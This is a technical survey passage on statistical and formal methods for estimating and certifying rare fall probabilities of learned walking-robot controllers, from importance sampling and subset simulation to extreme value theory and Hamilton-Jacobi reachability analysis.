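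Dietrich and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems, neither of them legged. The first was a cruise-control problem in which one car has to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the test used 3 m/s². The true failure probability, from 100 million plain samples, was 0.00845, and all the failures lay close to the edge of the supposedly safe set. As the number of samples N grew, the gap between the new bound and the true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the exact binomial bound shrank roughly as 1/√N.

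The other system, a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state, had to stay within a height range. With a million samples, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the new bound was 0.0138. Plain sampling gave 0.0143, and the true value was about 0.0137.

DNV, the assurance company that took part in the work, explains the method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* and stresses that the guarantee still depends on the simulator and the nominal distribution.

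### What the guard against unseen falls costs

The quadrotor result is a real improvement, but failures in 1.4% of runs aren't rare by the standards of a good walking controller. The method does worse as failures become rarer.

Suppose a million rollouts produce no falls, again with α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶. The average and the variance are both zero, so only the last term of the bound remains:

ε = 7 × ln(2,000,000) / (3 × 999,999 × 0.85) ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻⁵.

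The zero-fall rule for a million plain rollouts gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound from importance sampling is 2.9 times higher. This ratio is the product of three factors. The constant 7/3 contributes 2.33, because the inequality has to hold for any quantity with the same limits, not only for counts of falls. Using ln(2/β) instead of ln(1/β) contributes 1.05, because the method splits its error allowance between the average and the variance. The ceiling on the weights contributes 1.18.

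A better inequality could remove most of this penalty, but not the last factor. Falls may lie entirely outside the targeted region, where only the 85% of rollouts drawn from the nominal distribution can find them. If such falls have nominal probability p, the chance that all N rollouts miss them is (1 − 0.85p)^N. Setting this equal to β gives p ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so no valid black-box bound can be much lower than that after this kind of fall-free test, even with its targeted rollouts.

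For the earlier target of one fall per 1,000 hours, the Bernstein bound with α = 0.15 and β = 0.05 needs about 1.2 million fall-free 30-second rollouts, compared with 360,000 under the zero-fall rule.

The variance term doesn't disappear either, even if the search finds every failure. Suppose the targeted distribution is perfect, so that it produces only falls, in their nominal proportions. The share of test rollouts that end in a fall is then P = α + (1 − α)p, and each fall has the same weight, p/P. The variance of Z is

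p²(1/P − 1), or about p²(1 − α)/α when p is small.

Some variance remains because most rollouts still come from the nominal distribution and almost never end in a fall, so the number of falls in the test depends on chance. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, show that a different two-part mixture has the same limitation. Even with a perfect targeted part, the mixture's relative squared error can't drop below (1/w − 1)/N, where w is the share of samples drawn from the targeted part.

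Dietrich and colleagues attribute the 1/N convergence to an ideal limit in which the variance approaches zero, but a defensive mixture never reaches that limit. The gap shrinks as 1/N only while the last term of the bound is the larger one, and as 1/√N after that. The change would come at about 2 million samples for the cruise-control problem with α = 0.5 and β = 10⁻⁶, and at about 56,000 for the quadrotor with α = 0.15.

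This variance also gives a check on the quadrotor result. With a perfect targeted distribution, the expected bound is

0.0137 + 0.00017 + 0.00004 ≈ 0.0139.

Plain sampling would need about 7 million samples to match it. The published 0.0138 is slightly lower. Rounding and luck could explain the difference if the targeted region was close to ideal, but Dietrich and colleagues note that their region missed some failures.

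Estimating and certifying differ most when falls are very rare. If the fall probability is one in a million and the targeted distribution is perfect, with α = 0.15, about 570 rollouts are enough to estimate the probability with a relative standard error of 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million. But the Bernstein bound from the same 570 rollouts, at β = 0.05, is about 1.8%, or 18,000 times the true value. The estimate is accurate because the targeted distribution includes every fall, but the tester has no proof of that, and the bound must hold even if some falls are missing.

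With a million rollouts, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the Bernstein bound is tighter than the exact binomial bound only if plain sampling would produce more than about 44 falls. That corresponds to a fall probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, about five times the target of one fall per 1,000 hours. Below that probability, counting falls in plain rollouts typically gives the tighter bound, even if the targeted distribution is perfect.

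Importance sampling is therefore most useful for certification when the tester can prove something about scenarios outside the targeted region. With a proof that all falls lie inside that region, the tester could drop the nominal rollouts and sample only there, as in Ray and Thakkar's method. Without such a proof, the tester can still use targeted rollouts to find falls to fix and to show quickly that a controller is too dangerous to certify.

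### Choosing disturbances step by step

The methods so far fix the scenario before the rollout starts. A walking robot may fall because of a small push at the wrong moment, or a series of bumps that would each be harmless alone. To produce such falls often, a sampler has to choose each disturbance based on what the robot is doing at the time.

Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to do this. Given the system's current state s_t, the network provides a distribution q(x_t | s_t) from which the simulator draws the next disturbance x_t. The robot's own dynamics are the same under both distributions, so they cancel, and the weight of a whole rollout is the product of the ratios at each step:

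W = Π f(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t).

The method keeps a collection of rollouts, gradually replaces them with new ones that are closer to likely failures, and trains the network to reproduce their disturbances. It needs a continuous score of how close each rollout came to failing, because a record of only success or failure would give it too little to learn from at the start.

They tested it on four systems, none of them legged, with 50,000 simulations per run. Plain sampling would produce only one to three failures in 50,000 simulations. The table gives the average size of the error relative to the true failure probability.

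| System | True failure probability | Time steps | Error, plain sampling | Error, state-dependent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 9% |

For the pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found falls on both sides. The cross-entropy method had missed one side because it used the same distribution of pushes in every state.

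Multiplying ratios over many steps can produce extreme weights. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives the rollout a weight of about 17,000, and a ratio of 0.95 gives it a weight of about 0.00004. A walking controller running at 50 cycles a second completes 1,500 cycles in a 30-second rollout, so a sampler that changes the disturbance at every cycle would have to stay very close to the nominal distribution most of the time.

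Mixing in nominal disturbances at each step doesn't solve this, because the ceilings multiply too. The tester can instead decide once per rollout, using nominal disturbances throughout with probability 1 − α and the network's disturbances throughout with probability α. If W is the product above, the weight under this mixture is

1 / (1 − α + α/W),

which never exceeds 1/(1 − α), however long the rollout. The Bernstein bound then applies, with the same cost for unseen falls as before.

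*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied state-dependent sampling to a learned walking controller. A simulated Go2 quadruped crossed uneven ground in MuJoCo. At each step, the sampler chose a bump or hollow from 10,000 options that differed in position, width and height. A small neural network, trained on the last few steps before earlier failures, scored how risky each option was in the robot's current state. When any score was above 0.3, the sampler usually chose options in proportion to their scores, with 1% of the probability spread evenly over all of them. Otherwise it chose at random.

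The estimated failure probability from 119,990 weighted rollouts was 3.58 × 10⁻⁴. Failures included falling, getting stuck, hitting the ground hard with a thigh and running out of time. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in the same number of rollouts, while the weighted test produced at least 681, about 16 times as many. But more failures don't guarantee a more precise estimate, because a few large weights can dominate it. Spreading 1% of the choices evenly limits the weight to 100 per step, but over the 30 steps of a test rollout the limit becomes 10⁶⁰, far too high for a useful Bernstein bound.

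The effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², is a common check on the spread of the weights. It is the number of equally weighted trials that would be roughly as informative. In the same paper, 50 weighted trials of a physical robot arm placing a banana on a plate had an effective sample size of 12.4, so the estimated failure rate of 11.2% had a wide 95% interval, from 6.2% to 16.7%. Even a high effective sample size wouldn't rule out a missed failure region, because it depends only on the scenarios the sampler drew.

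He and colleagues also used the risk model to collect difficult terrain for training a second, specialist controller, and then to decide when the specialist should take over from the original. The estimated failure probability of the combined controller was 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, a reduction of 59%. Ovinnikov and colleagues also steer training with risk predictions, but they don't use them to estimate a failure probability.

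Using one risk model for training, switching and testing can make the measured improvement larger than the real one. If the model misses some kind of fall, the specialist gets little practice with it, the robot doesn't switch controllers when such a fall is about to happen, and the test rarely includes it. A separate batch of plain rollouts, sampled without the risk model, would give an independent check. Confirming a failure probability of 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 680,000 of these rollouts.

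## Using near-falls to reach rarer events

A margin is a continuous score of how close a rollout came to a fall, with a value below zero meaning that the robot fell. It can distinguish 1,000 calm rollouts from 1,000 in which the robot repeatedly came within a centimetre of falling without falling, while a fall count would be zero for both sets. Near-falls are much more common than falls, so several methods use them to estimate fall probabilities too small to measure by counting.

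### Margins for a walking robot

The simplest margins come from the definition of a fall. For Vincent and colleagues' simulated Ant, the margin could be the smallest distance between the torso's height and either end of its normal range. For Banuş and colleagues' quadruped, it could be the smallest angle remaining before the roll or pitch limit. Other quantities give earlier warning of particular kinds of fall.

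| Margin, taken at the worst moment of the rollout | Gives warning of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Torso height above the fall limit | Collapsing legs | May change little until the robot is already falling |
| Angle left before the roll or pitch limit | Tipping over | Misses a collapse straight down |
| Distance from the place where the robot must step to regain balance to the edge of its reach | Pushes too strong to recover from | Depends on a simplified model of balance |
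| Height of the swinging foot above the ground or a stair edge | Tripping | Misses slips |

A tester can combine several margins by taking the smallest, but must first put them on a common scale. There is no natural way to convert radians of tilt into centimetres of foot clearance, so the tester must choose the scaling, and for some methods this choice can greatly change the estimated fall probability.

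Torso height also has a gap in its values, with few rollouts ending up between a small dip and a fall. A robot that stumbles and recovers may dip by a few centimetres, but one that cannot recover falls to the ground. The sizes of the recovered dips may therefore be of little use for estimating how often the robot falls.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let J be minus a rollout's margin, so that J is above zero when the robot falls. The value-at-risk at level τ is the smallest value that J stays at or below with probability at least τ. At τ = 0.999, J exceeds this value in at most one rollout in 1,000. The conditional value-at-risk is the average of J over the worst 1 − τ of rollouts, so it also reflects how bad those rollouts are.

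Vincent and colleagues bound both from a finite number of rollouts. For value-at-risk, they sort the N costs from lowest to highest and use the kth, where k is the smallest number for which

P(at most k − 1 successes in N trials, each with success probability τ) ≥ 1 − β.

The bound is too low with probability at most β, whatever the distribution of costs. A suitable k exists once N is at least ln β / ln τ, which is 2,995 rollouts for τ = 0.999 and β = 0.05. The bound is the highest observed cost with 2,995 rollouts and the fifth highest with 10,000. If the fifth-lowest margin in 10,000 rollouts is 3 cm of torso height, the tester can be 95% confident that the torso stays at least 3 cm above the fall limit in at least 99.9% of rollouts.

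This gives more information than a fall count, but it doesn't help certify rarer falls. It still takes 2,995 trials for ε = 0.001, as under the zero-fall rule. Vincent and colleagues point out that checking whether the value-at-risk bound is at most zero is equivalent to checking whether the binomial bound on the fall probability is at most 1 − τ, so the result of either check depends only on the number of falls.

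The bound on conditional value-at-risk requires a known cap J_max that no cost can exceed. Let d = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), let J_(i) be the ith lowest cost, and let k now be the smallest number for which k/N ≥ τ + d. The bound is

[d J_max + (k/N − d − τ) J_(k) + (1/N) Σ J_(i)] / (1 − τ), where i runs from k + 1 to N.

It requires d to be at most 1 − τ, which means

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (2(1 − τ)²).

For τ = 0.999 and β = 0.05, this is about 1.5 million rollouts, 500 times as many as for value-at-risk. Even then, the bound equals the cap, so the tester learns nothing new. With 6 million rollouts, the bound is still halfway between the cap and the average cost of the worst one in 2,000 rollouts.

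The cost must be capped because a cost that occurs once in a billion rollouts will almost certainly not appear in the test, but if it is large enough, it can raise the average of the worst rollouts to any level. It hardly affects the value-at-risk, which depends on how many rollouts exceed a value, not by how much. Torso height has a natural cap because the torso can't sink through the floor. For other costs, Vincent and colleagues suggest clipping extreme values.

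The need for 1.5 million rollouts comes mostly from the inequality behind the formula, which limits the error in the whole observed distribution of costs at once. Combining the value-at-risk bound with the cap takes far fewer. After 5,990 rollouts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most one rollout in 2,000 costs more than the worst one observed, J_(N). At most half of the worst one in 1,000 can therefore cost more than J_(N), and those cost at most J_max. The conditional value-at-risk is then at most

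½ J_max + ½ J_(N).

This is looser than the formula's result from 6 million rollouts, but it takes a thousandth of the simulation.

Both of Vincent and colleagues' bounds are certificates, subject to the usual assumptions about the simulator. They tested the value-at-risk bound on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and the conditional value-at-risk bound on Swimmer, a jointed chain moving through fluid. Each bound used 100 rollouts, with τ = 0.7 and β = 0.2, and both held at least as often as guaranteed. The cost functions measured forward progress and effort, not falls, and the robots followed fixed motor commands, as the Ant did.

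### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches rare failures through a series of less rare near-failures. Engineers developed it for structures such as buildings, but *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique called multilevel splitting. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* dates that technique to 1951 and cites a 2019 application to self-driving controllers.

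Let m be the margin and t₁ > t₂ > … > t_K = 0 a series of thresholds. A rollout with a margin below one threshold is also below all the earlier ones, so the fall probability is a product:

p = P(m < t₁) × P(m < t₂ | m < t₁) × … × P(m < 0 | m < t_(K−1)).

Six factors of one in ten make one in a million, and a factor of one in ten is easy to estimate. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, set out the usual algorithm for electricity grids. Applied to a walking robot, it works as follows:

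1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the nominal distribution, run the robot in each, and set t₁ so that the 100 lowest margins are below it.
2. Starting from each of those 100 scenarios, generate nine more with margins below t₁. Together with the original 100, they make a new set of 1,000.
3. Set t₂ so that the 100 lowest margins in the new set are below it, and repeat.
4. When the next threshold would be zero or lower, stop and count the share of the current set that fell. Multiply this share by 0.1 for each threshold passed.

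Step 2 uses a Markov chain. The algorithm makes a small random change to each input of a scenario, such as the strength of a push or the height of a bump. If the inputs are independent, it accepts each change with probability min(1, f(new)/f(old)), where f is that input's nominal density. It then runs the robot in the changed scenario. If the margin is still below the threshold, the algorithm adds the new scenario to the set. Otherwise, it counts the old scenario again. Over a long enough chain, scenarios below the threshold appear in their nominal proportions.

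Estimating a fall probability of one in a million takes 5,500 rollouts, with 1,000 at the first level and 900 new ones at each of the other five. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) cites a recommended range of 10% to 30% for the share of rollouts kept at each level. Keeping a larger share makes the steps between levels smaller but requires more levels.

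If all the samples were independent, each level would contribute 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error, and six levels would give a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%. The real error is larger because scenarios in the same chain resemble each other. In Liu and colleagues' test, where the true failure probability was about one in 2,000, estimates from runs of 3,700 simulations varied by 33%, about twice what independent samples would give. If the same doubling held for six levels, the relative error for a one-in-a-million failure probability would be about 46%. Plain sampling would need more than 4 million rollouts to match that accuracy.

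The saving was smaller in the test itself, because failures were more common. Estimates from plain sampling with 3,700 simulations varied by 69%, and 22 of 100 runs found no failures. Plain sampling would have needed about 19,000 simulations, five times as many, to match subset simulation's accuracy. Subset simulation also produced 489 failures per run, compared with 1.6 for plain sampling. For a robot, a similar collection of falls could be useful even if the probability estimate were poor.

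Applying the method to a robot requires control over all the randomness in the simulator. A small change to a scenario must leave everything else the same, including the sensor noise. If the simulator adds noise at every control cycle, a 30-second rollout has at least 1,500 random inputs. Changing the random seed would replace all of them, so the new scenario would not be close to the old one.

### Neural bridge sampling

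Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard thresholds with a gradual preference for low margins. At stage k, scenario x has a density proportional to

f(x) e^(−c_k max(m(x), 0)).

At the start, c₀ = 0 gives the nominal distribution. As c_k increases, scenarios with large margins become rarer, while failures keep their nominal proportions among themselves. Let Z_k be the total of this expression over all scenarios. The failure probability is then

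p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_(K−1)) × (share of scenarios at stage K that fail).

Bridge sampling estimates each ratio from samples of both neighbouring stages, and the estimates are accurate when the two distributions overlap well. A neural network improves the overlap by learning a change of coordinates that makes each distribution closer to a standard Gaussian. The Markov chains also use the gradient of the margin, which shows how to change a scenario to bring the system closer to failure.

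Sinha and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling and multilevel splitting, giving each the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 per run. The table shows the typical relative error over ten runs, calculated from their mean squared errors. For the racing controllers, the figures include only the variation between runs, because even 2 million plain simulations didn't give a precise estimate of the true value.

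| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, first controller | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
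| Car racing, second controller | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The rocket's margin was how far inside the edge of a 15-metre landing zone it landed, and 100 numbers described the wind gusts. In MountainCar, a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that this network succeeds from a range of starting positions at zero speed, but it sometimes failed when Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed. The failing conditions formed such an irregular region that the Markov chains explored it poorly, and multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling.

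The racing test is the closest of these to a learned walking controller, because both drivers used neural networks to process camera images. Their average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but the driver with the higher average was about 2.6 times as likely to score 150 or less. The simulator couldn't provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a statistical model fitted to earlier results.

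The relative mean squared error is guaranteed to be at most 2KD/N, where K is the number of stages, N is the number of samples per stage, and D measures how poorly neighbouring distributions overlap. Because K grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, the total number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as (log p)², compared with 1/p for plain sampling. But this result holds only in the limit of many samples, with chains long enough to explore each distribution fully. A finite run that misses a kind of failure violates that condition, so the method produces an estimate rather than a certificate.

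### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of events worse than any in the data. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) gives the central result for this purpose, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem: for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. *EX-DRL* (2024), a paper on financial hedging, applies the same model to unusually low values. A robot's safety margin requires this version because near-falls are its low values.

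Let u be a low margin and consider the rollouts with m < u. The model says that the shortfall u − m exceeds z with probability

(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, this becomes e^(−z/σ). If ξ is positive, extreme shortfalls are more common, and if it is negative, shortfalls can't exceed σ/|ξ|. A fall is a shortfall greater than u, so

p ≈ P(m < u) × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

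Analysts commonly set the threshold so that about 5% of the data lie beyond it, then use maximum likelihood to choose the σ and ξ that make the observed data most probable (*ExGAN*, 2020). A less extreme threshold leaves more data to fit, but the Pareto model may not describe the tail accurately from that point (*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, 2026).

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 rollouts, and in 100 of them the torso comes within 10 cm of the fall limit. The fitted scale is σ = 1 cm. The worst of the 100 will typically have a shortfall of about 5 cm, so the tester has to extrapolate over the remaining 5 cm. With 100 data points, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. Holding σ fixed, an error of that size in either direction has a drastic effect:

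| Shape ξ | Estimated fall probability |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The same 2,000 rollouts are therefore compatible with a robot that never falls and with one that falls once in 20,000 rollouts. More rollouts would narrow the range, but only if the Pareto model holds all the way to the fall limit. The theorem describes the limit of increasingly extreme thresholds and doesn't specify when a threshold is extreme enough. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) notes that the assumptions behind such extrapolation are difficult or impossible to verify.

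Road safety researchers use the method to estimate crash rates from near misses, which they often measure by the time left before two vehicles would collide. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) extrapolates from near misses in a traffic simulator and compares the predictions with the number of crashes on real roads. This comparison properly tests the extrapolation, but a new walking controller has no record of past falls to compare predictions with.

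Work on learned controllers has applied extreme value theory to training. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use tail models to train controllers to avoid rare, very bad outcomes. An inaccurate tail model may still improve training, but a fall probability calculated from it could be badly wrong.

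### When near-falls lead to the wrong falls

Subset simulation assumes that the scenarios with the lowest margins lie on the way to the most common failures. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives examples where this assumption is false. In one, a system with two independent standard normal variables fails if u₁ is above 5 or u₂ is below −4. For a robot, u₁ could represent a sideways push and u₂ the clearance of a foot over a stair edge. The failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from u₂.

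Subset simulation gives the right answer when the margin is the smaller of 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂. Breitung then replaces 4 + u₂ with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same point, so exactly the same scenarios fail. The reported estimate is now 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low, because the samples move towards the rarer failure.

This error arises when the formula's S-shaped curve is multiplied by 100. The second margin then stays near 50 until u₂ nearly reaches −4, so the first margin decides the ranking. There is only about a 4% chance that the first 1,000 scenarios include even one that the ranking selects for its low u₂. The later levels therefore start from scenarios with high u₁ and mostly explore the rarer failure. The formula as printed wouldn't cause this error, because its curve never rises above 0.5 while 5 − u₁ is usually near 5, so the lowest margins would still lead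 towards the common failure.

A slipping foot can produce the same pattern. Torso tilt may hardly change as friction decreases, until the foot suddenly slides and the robot falls. If sideways pushes cause frequent wobbles, the lowest margins will come from pushes, even if slips cause most of the falls. Extreme value theory has the same weakness, because a tail fitted to 2,000 rollouts with wobbles contains no information about a slip that occurs once in 100,000. For gradient-based methods such as neural bridge sampling, the gradient just before the slip does not indicate the coming jump.

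Another of Breitung's examples has four equally likely failure regions, arranged symmetrically. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four regions 9 times, three 29 times, two 11 times and one once. Breitung warns that missing regions could make the estimate too low. The estimate need not be too low under perfect symmetry, because the same share of scenarios passes each threshold in every region. But if some regions become rare more quickly than others, losing certain regions can change the estimate greatly. Either way, a developer would miss some of the falls that need fixing.

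Smoothing the thresholds doesn't solve the problem. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) tested sequential importance sampling, a relative of subset simulation with gradual thresholds. On a vehicle suspension model with a failure probability of 1.32 × 10⁻⁶, the method found no failures in 100 runs of about 16,500 simulations each. Plain sampling would find about two on average with the same total number of simulations. On another of Breitung's examples, the average estimate was reasonable, but the standard deviation was 2.8 times the average because some runs found the main failure region and others missed it.

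Kinnear and DiazDelaO's alternative starts many separate searches and keeps each new one away from areas that earlier searches have covered. For the suspension model, its estimates of the failure probability averaged 1.42 × 10⁻⁶, with a variation of only 4%, using about 2,200 simulations per run. Their settings limit the number of starting points to about ten, and they acknowledge that the method will almost certainly underestimate the failure probability if the number of important failure regions is larger than that.

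Helal and Elvira instead keep several sampling distributions active at once, so that no single one dominates the search. On a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, two distributions with 100 samples each per round had a relative error of 25%, compared with 73% for an older method that used one distribution and 200 samples per round. Failures occurred about once in 290 trials, which is common enough to check by plain sampling.

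Breitung's most serious objection is that subset simulation can fail without any sign that it has failed. Even when it works, its estimates are skewed, so an interval based only on their average and standard deviation can be misleading.

### Turning an estimate into a certificate

Margins don't remove the limit on black-box testing, because a robot that falls only in a few untested scenarios can have the same margins everywhere else as one that never falls. To get past this limit, the tester has to assume or prove that such isolated falls don't exist.

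Subset simulation makes that assumption implicitly, through its Markov chains. Suppose the tester fixed the six thresholds in advance and could draw 1,000 independent scenarios at each level, with 100 passing the threshold each time. The exact binomial bound, with β = 0.05 divided equally among the levels, would limit each factor to about 0.126. Multiplying the six bounds would certify a fall probability of at most about 4 in a million from 6,000 rollouts. The limit for black-box testing at that ε is about 240,000 rollouts.

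The calculation is valid, but drawing independent scenarios takes more rollouts than it counts. Plain sampling needs about 100,000 rollouts to draw one scenario from below the fifth threshold. A Markov chain needs far fewer because it stays close to earlier scenarios, but this can also make it miss a separate kind of fall. A certificate would require a proven limit on how far the chain's samples can be from independent ones, and there is no obvious way to prove such a limit for a walking simulator with foot contacts.

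None of the experiments described above with subset simulation, neural bridge sampling and extreme value theory used a learned legged controller. A useful first trial would use an early version of a walking controller that falls about once in 10,000 rollouts. A million plain rollouts would produce about 100 falls, enough to check whether the estimate from a chosen margin is right and whether it misses any kind of fall. Success would support using that margin on the finished controller, as long as later training hadn't introduced a new way of falling.

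## Worst-case reachability analysis of walking robots

Reachability analysis is a way to try to prove that a fall is impossible, which no number of rollouts can show. It follows whole sets of states through the robot's equations of motion, instead of one simulated robot at a time. Researchers have done this for walking models with two or four state variables. For humanoids, they have trained neural networks to approximate the same calculation, but an approximation can label a dangerous state as safe.

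### Sets of states in a system with impacts

Between footfalls, the robot's state x changes smoothly at a rate f(x, u, d), where u is the motor command and d is a disturbance. When the swinging foot lands, the state reaches a switching surface S and jumps:

x⁺ = Δ(x⁻).

The reset map Δ swaps the roles of the legs and changes the velocities to account for the impact.

In such a system, the reachable set includes the states the robot can enter after any number of impacts. If this set contains no fallen states, the robot can't fall. A forward invariant set is one that the robot, once inside, never leaves, either through smooth motion or a jump at an impact. Finding an invariant set with no fallen states proves that a robot starting inside it will never fall.

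The region of attraction of a gait is the set of states from which the robot eventually settles back into that gait. Returning to the same gait is a stricter requirement than staying upright, because a robot that ends up in a different gait hasn't fallen.

Byl and Tedrake's rimless wheel is simple enough to analyse by hand. With eight one-metre spokes, its return map reduces to

ω′² = 0.5 ω² + b(γ),

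where ω is the rotation speed and b(γ) increases with the slope γ. Suppose every slope lies between 4° and 12°, for which b is about 0.017 and 1.40. If ω² is between 0.034 and 2.79, the next ω² is in the same range, since 0.5 × 0.034 + 0.017 = 0.034 and 0.5 × 2.79 + 1.40 ≈ 2.79. A wheel rolling at between 0.18 and 1.67 radians per second therefore stays in that range and never stops.

This proof covers every starting speed in the range and every sequence of slopes between 4° and 12°, however improbable. It no longer applies if even one slope is 3.5°, although a wheel moving at its usual speed would keep rolling. On the random ground that Byl and Tedrake used, about one slope in 130 is outside the 4° to 12° range, so the proof doesn't apply to that ground.

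A proof also holds only for the model it assumes. The walking models below all fix the standing foot to the ground, so none of the results covers slipping.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) points out that no algorithm can compute exact reachable sets for every hybrid system. Practical methods therefore approximate, and a proof requires the approximation to be conservative. An estimated reachable set must contain the true set, and an estimated region of attraction must lie inside the true region.

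### Sum-of-squares Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V is zero on the gait and positive at every other nearby state, like height in a bowl. If V keeps decreasing, the robot returns to the gait.

Manchester, Tobenkin and colleagues (2010), in *Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles of Walking Robots*, describe each state by its phase in the gait and its deviation x⊥ from the gait at that phase. They look for a function V that meets these conditions wherever V ≤ 1:

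- During smooth motion, dV/dt ≤ −c|x⊥|² for some positive constant c.
- At an impact, V is no higher just after the foot lands than just before.
- The phase remains well defined.

The states with V ≤ 1 then lie inside the region of attraction.

The region contains infinitely many states, so the computer can't check them one by one. Instead, it uses the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it is never below zero. To prove the condition on dV/dt, the computer looks for a polynomial L such that L and

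−dV/dt − c|x⊥|² − L(1 − V)

are both sums of squares. Wherever V ≤ 1, the term L(1 − V) is at least zero, so the condition must hold. The search alternates between improving L and enlarging the region, and each half is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

Manchester and colleagues applied the method to a compass-gait walker with four state variables, walking downhill with a hip motor under linear feedback control. After four rounds of optimisation, the resulting region allowed much larger deviations in the swinging leg than in the standing leg.

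This result falls slightly short of a proof. The method needs polynomial equations, so the researchers replaced the walker's equations of motion with third-order Taylor approximations, and they checked the conditions at only 40 phases of the gait. They then tested 400,000 points on the region's boundary with the true equations and found that V was increasing at 104 of them. This V therefore doesn't prove that the walker recovers from those points, but the walker may still do so, and another Lyapunov function might prove it.

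### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (Choi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) starts with a narrow tube around the gait, inside which a known controller can bring the robot back to the gait. It then works backwards to calculate every state from which the robot can reach the tube by a time T.

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the gait minus the radius of the tube, so l is zero or negative inside the tube. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the robot can reach between times t and T if the motors try to reduce it and the disturbance tries to increase it. The robot can reach the tube if V is zero or less. Over a short time δ, the best result is either the current l or the best one available from the next state:

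V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min_u max_d V(x + f(x, u, d)δ, t + δ) }.

Letting δ shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi equation,

min{ ∂V/∂t + min_u max_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), l(x) − V } = 0,

with V(x, T) = l(x) at the end. (Several equations in the paper have the minimum and maximum the other way round, but its algorithm uses this order.)

The contribution of Choi and colleagues is a rule for impacts:

V(x, t) = V(Δ(x), t) for every x on the switching surface.

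A robot that reaches a state x just before an impact jumps immediately to the state Δ(x) just after it, so both states have the same future and must have the same value V. The computer stores V on a grid of states and steps backwards in time. At each step, it copies the value at Δ(x) to x, which adds almost no computing time.

For a rimless wheel on a constant slope, a calculation on a grid of 201 × 201 points recovered the whole region of attraction, which was already known from an exact calculation. The sum-of-squares method had recovered only part of it. For a compass-gait walker, the calculation used a grid of 21.8 million points and covered 1.5 seconds, or about two steps.

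When Choi and colleagues fixed the controller to a model-based design, the calculated region covered only a small neighbourhood of the gait. Allowing the hip motor to do anything within its limits made the region much larger, adding states from which the walker recovers by putting its foot down early and using the impact. Adding an unknown hip torque proportional to the joint's speed shrank this larger region, but it still included states from which the model-based controller failed.

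The larger regions show what some controller could achieve. Certifying an installed controller requires the calculation that gave the small region, which uses that controller's own commands. To analyze falls directly, the analyst replaces the tube with the set of fallen states and swaps the roles of the motors and the disturbance.

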